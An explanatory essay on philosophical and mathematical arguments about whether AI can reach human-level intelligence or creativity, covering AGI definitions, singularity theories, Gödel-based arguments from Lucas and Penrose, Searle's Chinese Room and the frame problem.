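# Arguments that AI will never reach human-level intelligence or creativity, and the singularity as a belief system

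## What do sceptics of human-level AI deny, and what do believers in a singularity assert?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that nobody will ever build one, or that no machine will ever be creative in the way people are. Others expect machines to overtake people soon and set off a runaway acceleration, called the singularity. The two positions concern different questions, so someone can think AGI likely within a few years and still regard the singularity as a fantasy.

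### Computation, networks and training

Many arguments about what machines can never do start from the 1930s idea of an effective method. A "computer" was then a clerk who worked out numbers by rote, and logicians wanted an exact account of what such a clerk could calculate. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in a finite number of steps. Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed instructions. Alonzo Church independently proposed a quite different formal account, and the two turned out to define the same set of mathematical functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective method can. Some functions lie outside this set. The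 best-known takes the number assigned to a Turing machine and returns 1 if that machine eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. No Turing machine can compute this function for every case.

People often apply the Church–Turing thesis too broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that it concerns what a human clerk can compute, not what brains or all possible machines can do. A popular argument holds that a computer could do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. The second premise is a separate claim about physics, and it remains an open question. Believers therefore cannot derive AGI from the thesis alone, and sceptics who argue from uncomputable functions that AGI is impossible must also show that human minds do something uncomputable.

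The machines now at issue are neural networks, which are in effect very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one, uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next example.

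A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability *p*. The training penalty is −ln *p* for the token that actually came next, which is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 if it gave 1/100. To generate text, the system picks a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and runs again. The later training rewards answers that human judges prefer or that pass a program's check. The training examples come from a statistical source called the training distribution, and much of the dispute over LLMs is about how far a system can get beyond it.

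Apart from the random choice among likely tokens, every step an LLM takes is arithmetic that a person could do by hand, given enough time and paper. Any limit on what Turing machines can compute therefore also applies to LLMs, and the argument has to be about whether it applies to people.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term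 memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% qualifies as AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new memories. Developers compensate by feeding the model long stretches of text each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues think hides the weakness. They concede that the total score can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but had no lasting memory would still be badly impaired, and that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice.

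Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the claim that LLMs show a form of general intelligence goes back to tests in which GPT-4 solved novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Yet GPT-4 scores only 27% on the ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the definition strictly and concludes that none of the systems in the 2025 study meets it, because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that the definition does not settle whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

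Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This objection applies to the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. It is much weaker against the charter's definition, since no iPhone outperforms people at most work. The charter's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues could also give different results for the same system. A system with no lasting memory might still do a great deal of paid work, while one with a perfect score might lack the specialist knowledge that employers pay for.

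### Three meanings of "singularity"

A superintelligence would go further than human-level AI, greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all fields. Most discussions of a singularity involve superintelligence, but "singularity" has at least three meanings, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

One idea behind the singularity is the intelligence explosion, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good's article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. He thought it more probable than not that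 someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In passages collected on organism.earth, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. The philosopher David Chalmers keeps the structure of Good's argument in *The Singularity*, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn.

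The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted the runaway but emphasised the limits of prediction, describing the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky gives a strong form of the argument. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can predict anything about a world run by cleverer minds. This seems too strong, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, not all of which rely on AI: computers that "wake up", networks that "wake up" together with their users, people linked so closely to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if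 this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

*The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which people merge with their technology. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he derives his most quoted figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten decades, each at twice the rate of the one before, give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The same method gives about 20 years for the whole twentieth century, or 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The calculation assumes that "progress" is a single quantity with a measurable rate, and that the rate will keep doubling. On Kurzweil's account, growth stays finite throughout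 and looks like a break only to people who have not merged with the machines.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. Their modest forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will stay on its old curve just when Good's feedback should speed it up.

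### Five things a sceptic might mean

The claim that "machines will never do it" is just as loose. Its boldest version is that AGI is impossible in principle. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians do something no computation can do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who speculate that some real physical processes are uncomputable. Even if he is right, his argument would rule out only Turing machines, not every possible machine. If brains exploit uncomputable physics, perhaps an engineered device could too.

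A weaker version is that AGI is possible in principle but out of reach in practice. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity might never come for this reason. That conclusion also requires hardware growth to stall, because a factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, which would take about 66 years at one doubling every two years. Vinge suggested that growth could stall because designing ever more complex chips becomes too hard. Other practical arguments rest on the complexity of the mind, or on the amount of computing that learning would take.

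The remaining positions all allow that AGI is possible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, though other designs might. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, guessed the year 2200 for AGI when the writer Martin Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who turned to brain research, rejects only the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that a self-improving computer would still run into limits on how big and fast computers can be, and would just reach them a bit sooner.

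| Claim | Representative | What follows if it is true | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Penrose | No computer reaches AGI, so none becomes superintelligent | That computers cannot take over a great deal of human work |
| Impossible in practice | The minority at the 1992 workshop, if hardware growth also stalls | No AGI while the obstacle stands | That any law of nature forbids AGI |
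| Not by present methods (the method claim) | LeCun | Bigger LLMs will not become AGI | That AGI is far off, since someone may find another method soon |
| Not soon (the timing claim) | Brooks | No AGI for generations | That AGI is impossible, or that its arrival would be gentle |
| No explosion | Hawkins | Machine intelligence levels off | That AGI is unlikely, or late |

An intelligence explosion that ends far above people in nearly every field has to pass through the human level, so if no machine can reach that level, a singularity through AI is impossible. But a machine could still, in theory, keep improving its successors at a few tasks without ever matching people at the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as a system that carries out the whole of AI research without human input, and they allow that it might come before AGI. Vinge's routes through better brains and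 closer links between people and computers would also still be possible, as would plain acceleration.

AGI could exist without a singularity. AGI requires one machine at the human level, but an intelligence explosion also requires, in Yudkowsky's terms, that each improvement trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that threshold, the gains die away.

The claims also differ in what evidence would refute them. If someone switched on an AGI tomorrow, Brooks would be wrong, Penrose would be wrong if it ran on an ordinary computer, and LeCun would be wrong if it were an LLM. Hawkins could still be right. Another decade without AGI would be compatible with all five positions and do little to decide between them.

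### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Some of the most famous arguments against thinking machines concern whether machines could understand or be conscious, not how well they could perform. Performance means producing results, such as answers, proofs and designs. Understanding here means grasping what symbols are about, a property of thoughts that philosophers call intentionality. Consciousness means having experiences. Both definitions of AGI above concern performance, as does Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

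The philosopher John Searle, the clearest case, denies that running a program is enough for understanding. Yet when he asked whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, he answered "demonstrably 'Yes'" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought this followed trivially from Church's thesis, but as above, it does not. A good enough simulation of a brain would give the same answers as the brain, so AGI can arrive even if Searle is right about understanding. Vinge missed this, perhaps because he pictured the coming machines as "awake", and wrote that there might never be a singularity if either Searle's or Penrose's critique was valid. But a machine that designs a better machine has done so whether or not it experiences anything. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a more careful case for an intelligence explosion, which does not assume that machines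 have consciousness or human-like intentionality.

The same distinction applies to creativity. Under the standard definition in psychology, a product is creative if it is both new and effective, and a machine's product can meet or fail that definition just as a person's can. A critic who thinks that creating something requires intention or experience could accept that every machine product meets it and still deny that the machine created anything. To conclude that there is a limit on what machines can achieve, the critic also needs the premise that some tasks cannot be done without understanding them.

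## Does Gödel's theorem show that human minds exceed machines?

The best-known argument that AGI is impossible in principle starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is beyond dispute, but people disagree about what else one has to assume to draw a conclusion about minds from it.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, precise enough that a machine could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic.

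The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, sets out how to construct such a statement. Call the system F.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number. Checking whether proof number *y* is a proof of formula number *x* is then a routine calculation on two numbers.
2. "Formula number *x* has no proof in F" now becomes a statement of arithmetic: no number *y* passes the check for *x*.
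3. Write a formula with a blank in it that says, of whatever code number goes in the blank, "take the formula with this number, put the number in its blank, and the result has no proof in F". Then fill the blank with this formula's own code number. The formula that the finished sentence describes turns out to be the sentence itself.

The finished sentence, G(F), is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G(F), some number would code that proof. This could be proved in F by calculation, so F would also prove the negation of G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true. G(F) is an ordinary claim that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer could check for any given number. "This program never halts" is a claim of the same kind.

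All of this reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". Gödel's second theorem follows. A consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G(F) as well.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can be a complete model of the mind:

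1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. Written out on paper, these are the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
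4. The person can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for every other machine. Engineers can add the missing sentence as an axiom, or even a routine that keeps adding such sentences, but the result is a new machine with a Gödel sentence of its own.

Lucas claimed less than people often suppose. He allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. AI's recent proofs of new theorems therefore do not count against him. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might come to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer be a "machine" in his sense. His argument therefore does little to settle whether engineers can build AGI, since an artificial mind that matched people would be AGI whatever Lucas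 called it.

Alan Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind. He agreed that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. People give wrong answers too, and a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since another machine may get it right. Lucas replied that his opponent must name a single machine that can do everything a mind can, so it is enough to find a question that machine gets wrong. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that people have no such limits.

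It is easy to write a sentence that puts a person in the machine's position. Daryl McCullough, one of Penrose's critics, proposed "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Penrose cannot hold it as an unassailable belief without making it false, though everyone else can see that it is true if his unassailable beliefs are all true. Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentators, called such sentences a travesty of Gödel's, too close to the paradoxical "This sentence is false." He has a point, because Gödel's sentence is plain arithmetic and McCullough's is about somebody's beliefs. But if Penrose's arithmetical beliefs did come from a consistent program, there would also be a true arithmetical sentence that he could not unassailably believe.

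### Do people know that they are consistent?

The weak step in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove this too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if some sound formal system F (one that proves only truths) captured our reasoning, we could prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but we could not see that F is consistent. He finds nothing paradoxical in this, because F might be as complex as the brain, and there is no reason to think that people can tell whether any system of that size is consistent. For example, someone with a copy of a neural network's weights knows exactly which machine it is, but cannot tell by inspecting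 them whether its answers about arithmetic will ever contradict each other.

Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people are selective and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He thought human inconsistencies were like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation.

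This is a good reply to Putnam, but it does not show that people can tell their methods are consistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. He falls back on the claim that we may assert our own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it if we are to think at all. A machine could also use its own consistency as a working assumption without listing it among its theorems, so this argument doesn't separate people from machines either.

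In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted in 2003), Paul Benacerraf identified another hidden assumption in the argument, that if a person is a machine, she can know which one. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Shapiro 2006), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, states what remains of the argument without this assumption. If an idealised version of a person is any given machine, the person cannot *prove* that she is, although she might have very good evidence for it.

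Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he had never meant to give a direct proof, only "a schema of disproof" for any particular machine someone proposes. According to an abstract of the reply, he also argued that mechanism has no content if we know nothing about which machine we are. This is hard to accept, because "the brain carries out some computation, too complicated for anyone to write down" is a definite claim about the world that brain research could support or undermine.

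Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations. His theorem does not prove which of these is true.

### Penrose's stronger version

Roger Penrose made his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and rebuilt it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He starts with the modest conclusion that human mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find out what is true. If they knew the algorithm and knew that it was sound, they would know that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not establish. Penrose noted that none of his nine commentators disputed this conclusion.

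Defenders of AI reply that mathematicians may be using a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but thinks it very far-fetched. He argues that the algorithm would have to handle subtle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and that such questions played no part in the natural selection of our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which mathematicians later put to new uses. But they could have put a general capacity to the same uses even if it were computational.

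He also finds it implausible that mathematicians, who share their methods of proof and can explain them to each other, are following an algorithm that nobody can understand. Chalmers objects that Penrose is picturing a list of axioms and rules that a person could inspect one by one. A simulation of a brain would not look like that, and could be an unreadable network that still produces proofs anyone can check line by line.

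*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed and which he rates much higher. It does not require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. In Penrose's 1996 restatement it goes roughly like this:

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures every method of mathematical proof open to people. For short, she supposes that she is F.
2. She trusts those methods, so she concludes that if she is F, then F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", is then sound as well.
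3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But she has just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that she is F, and F′ should be able to reach whatever she can work out on that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. Since F could have been any system, no system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that she is consistent, rather than to any assumption about F. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, he argues that anyone with this certainty runs into a contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". She can see that believing S would make her inconsistent. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S and is inconsistent.

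Penrose replied that the trouble comes from letting her judge every kind of sentence. He restricts her to claims that some computation never halts, which include the Gödel sentences of formal systems. He imagines an oracle that asserts such a claim exactly when it is true. The oracle can trust itself without contradiction because no program outputs exactly what it believes, so S is not a claim about a computation.

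That is, the premise does not refute itself, and the reply works to that extent. If the reasoner is a program, S becomes a claim about a computation and the contradiction returns, as Penrose wants. But his argument still requires human mathematicians to be certain, and rightly so, that their methods are sound. A defender of AI can say that they are merely very confident. Penrose warns that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. This is a reason to believe that it is sound, but it falls far short of unassailable knowledge.

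He also says that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but that these are correctable, and that what lies beyond computation is the ideal standard they aim at. He allows that it may seem "not unreasonable" that the mathematicians themselves are entirely computational, though he then asks how they could have access to such a standard. This is a large concession for the question of AGI, because a machine would only have to match real mathematicians.

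Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thinks Penrose's argument does nothing to support his view. He lists several technical slips in the book, chiefly a confusion between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. Penrose admitted that one and corrected it in later printings, and Feferman does not think the slips alone undermine the conclusion. His own doubts about mechanism come from observing how mathematicians work. They rely on rules of thumb, insight and inspiration rather than searching through all possible proofs until one ends in the right theorem. A neural network does not have to search through all possible proofs either, so this is an argument against one crude picture of a mathematical machine, not against machines in general.

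### Non-computable physics

If mathematical understanding is beyond computation, and brains are physical, then some physical process in the brain must be beyond computation. Penrose expects a future theory of physics to describe that process. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but measuring it always yields just one of them. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so that they collapse to a single state without an observer.

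He and Stuart Hameroff propose that the important collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Each collapse would select one of several arrangements of the proteins, probably across thousands of neurons at a time, and so change the strengths of the connections between those neurons. The selection of the arrangement would be the non-computable element.

Penrose acknowledges that nobody has discovered the theory yet, and he describes his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable as "far from conclusive". He agrees with one critic that it is hard to see how microtubules could maintain a superposition, or how the superposition could spread from one neuron to the next. He also accepts that non-computability alone would not be enough. Gödel's style of reasoning works just as well against a Turing machine with an oracle that solves the halting problem, so the new physics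 would have to go beyond those machines and a long series of stronger ones. The argument rules out so much that its premises seem suspect.

Chalmers thinks that a reader who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason left to accept the physics. Penrose disagrees and says there are powerful reasons within physics to revise quantum theory. Perhaps there are, but they would support a new account of measurement, and it would take something more to show that mathematicians' brains use it.

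### A theorem about accuracy and trust

A recent result uses the same mathematics to reach a narrower conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), consider AI systems that either answer a problem or abstain. They define three properties:

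- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It can abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Their grounds may be a proof, a record of testing or a mistake.
- A system is a *human-level reasoner* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

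No system can have all three. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. Let A be the AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program D that takes as input another program P and a supposed step-by-step record of A's work on P. D checks the record and stops unless it is a genuine record of A concluding that P always halts. If it is, D runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's.

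Suppose that A is accurate. D only runs P when A has certified that P always halts, so D always halts too. But A must abstain on D. If A certified D, someone could give D its own code and the genuine record of that certification as input. D would then run itself on this input and return something different from what it returns, which is impossible. People who trust A, however, can take its accuracy as given and prove in a few lines that D always halts, which solves a problem that A cannot.

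Engineers could retrain A to deal with D, but another program would then cause the same trouble for the retrained system, just as in Lucas's argument. The problem also arises with finite running times. Panigrahy and Sharan describe search problems of any chosen size *T* that A cannot solve in fewer than about *T* steps, although a short proof of fixed length gives the answer.

The human proof, though, assumes that A is accurate, which people who trust A need not have established. Without that assumption, they can prove only that if A is accurate, then D always halts, and a machine can prove that too. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could also solve the problem as easily as they do. The gap is therefore between A and anyone, human or machine, who trusts A. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

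AGI escapes the theorem most easily by being fallible, as people are. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Panigrahy and Sharan have a version for systems that give probabilities instead of certain answers, but it requires each probability to be within 0.25 of the truth for every program, not just on average. A system that is sometimes confidently wrong does not meet that condition.

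Their standard for human-level reasoning is also unusually strict, since failing on one contrived program disqualifies a system. OpenAI's charter and Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI less strictly, so a system could meet either definition and still have to abstain on D.

The theorem matters more to people who want guarantees. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other questions about what programs do, including whether a program ever enters a state that its users have defined as harmful. If a checker always halts, does nothing harmful itself and never gives a wrong verdict, people who rely on it as infallible can classify some program that it cannot.

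## Can a machine understand, or tell what matters in an open-ended world?

Gödel's theorem is about what a program can prove, but other philosophers base their arguments on what a program lacks. Searle argued that it lacks understanding, and his Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus held that formal rules cannot capture the know-how people use in everyday life. Opponents of AGI often cite the two together, as the blog essay *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* did in October 2025, but only Dreyfus's argument implies that machines will fail at some tasks.

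### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but the program could answer by using a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the computer literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view strong AI and attacked it with a thought experiment:

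1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits alone in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes.
2. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions about the story. The symbols that the rules tell him to hand back are answers, and the rules are the program.
3. The rules are so good, and he becomes so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
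4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He also answers questions about English stories, and those he does understand.
5. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

The most common reply is that the system as a whole understands Chinese, and that Searle is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

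This assumes that no part of a person can do what the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's objection that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. David Cole adds that if people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his own ignorance proves little. But this doesn't show that anyone there does understand, and Searle complained that his critics simply insisted on it.

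Defenders of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that it could understand if it had a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. Jerry Fodor replies that a man in the robot's head provides the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that other kinds might still produce understanding.

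The program could instead copy, synapse by synapse, the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and imagines a man opening and closing the valves as the program directs. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so he concludes that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but leaves out whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding. He relies here less on his own experience in the room than on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. Ray Kurzweil replied that concentrations of neurotransmitters are also meaningless in themselves, so by the same reasoning brains would not understand anything.

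Searle wrote that an artefact would think if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, and that a different chemistry might also work, just as something other than chlorophyll might photosynthesise. But he doesn't specify which causal powers matter, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. In the third step he grants that the program's Chinese is flawless, and he had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers only as powerful tools for studying the mind. Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the consequence by imagining that chips gradually replace the cells in your brain. If Searle is right, you would go on speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also interprets Searle's argument as being about the internal,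 subjective side of thought.

Searle's argument applies to LLMs as much as to Schank's program, because it covers any program, whether engineers wrote its rules or a training algorithm produced them.

Later versions of the argument focus on learning from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols lead only to other symbols to a beginner trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The linguist Emily Bender imagined a person who knows neither Thai nor its alphabet, alone in a library of Thai books. According to *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), she argues that this person could never work out what the words mean, because nothing in the library connects the words to the world. Her argument weakens once a system also learns from pictures or from moving objects around, but Searle's does not, because he counts a camera's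 output as more symbols.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an "ambiguity barrier" stops LLMs from tying words to definite concepts. He calls their dialogues "amazingly fluent", so he too disputes their understanding rather than their performance. On the other side, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the standard replies to Searle never define understanding, so he can always answer "but that's not real understanding". It also points out that a room that passes for a Chinese speaker must answer arithmetic questions about any numbers. A finite stock of stored answers couldn't do that, so the rules must include a general method of calculation. Searle could accept this, since a person can follow a method for multiplying numerals without being able to read them.

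Schüle (2024) takes a qualified middle position in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He asks what an LLM's words and sentences could mean under the classical theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether these systems understand.

### Know-how and the frame problem

Dreyfus did make a claim about performance. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that programmers can write out human understanding as explicit rules. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people mostly deal with the world through bodily skill. Someone carrying a tray through a crowded café sees a gap and turns her shoulder without consulting a list of facts, and she probably couldn't say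 what rule she followed, if there was one. To give a computer the same skill, a programmer must describe it, and Dreyfus thought any description would leave out the sense of the whole situation that makes the skill work.

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is a concrete case of this difficulty. It began as a technical problem about using logic to describe the effects of actions. Suppose one formula gives an object's colour after someone paints it, and another gives its position after someone moves it. If you paint a box blue and move it into the garden, a program cannot deduce from these formulas that the box is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Somebody has to add a third formula to rule that out. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this can take almost *M* × *N* extra formulas, or almost 100,000 for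 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Researchers wanted to replace all of these with one default rule: things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, while a default must give way to exceptions, such as carrying the box into a vat of paint. Researchers then developed logics that can express it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

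Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it. Take a robot that stores its knowledge as a large set of sentences and has to make a cup of tea:

1. The robot takes a cup out of the cupboard and updates the cup's location. The room temperature and the location of the teapot have not changed.
2. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only the facts directly connected with its goal will still have the spoon listed as being in the cupboard.
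3. Checking every stored sentence after every movement would catch the spoon. But a robot with anything like human knowledge would have far too many sentences to check.
4. The robot should therefore check only what is relevant, which depends on the task. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is ready to fill. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that a patch of shelf is now bare.
5. To apply the right rules of relevance, the robot must first recognise what situation it is in. It has to do so from the relevant features of that situation, and picking those out requires a wider context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

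Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He argued that anything a person knows could be relevant to anything else. Defenders of AI replied that people overlook things too, so a robot only needs rough rules about what to ignore. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how the robot would decide what to ignore. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the philosophers' versions of the problem "merely superficially related" to the original technical one. He is right at least that solving the technical problem doesn't solve the philosophers' versions.

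Much of this depends on the robot storing its knowledge as sentences. An LLM that reads about someone taking a cup out of a cupboard has no database of sentences to update. Its weights turn the whole passage into probabilities for the next token, and an earlier mention of a spoon can change those probabilities without any rule about spoons. There is also no regress, because the network doesn't need to apply a rule of relevance before it responds. It may still get the spoon wrong, but researchers can measure how often it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who argue that the frame problem also arises for neural networks. If they are right, it is a problem of learning which details to respond to, and no longer a proof that nobody could finish writing the rules.

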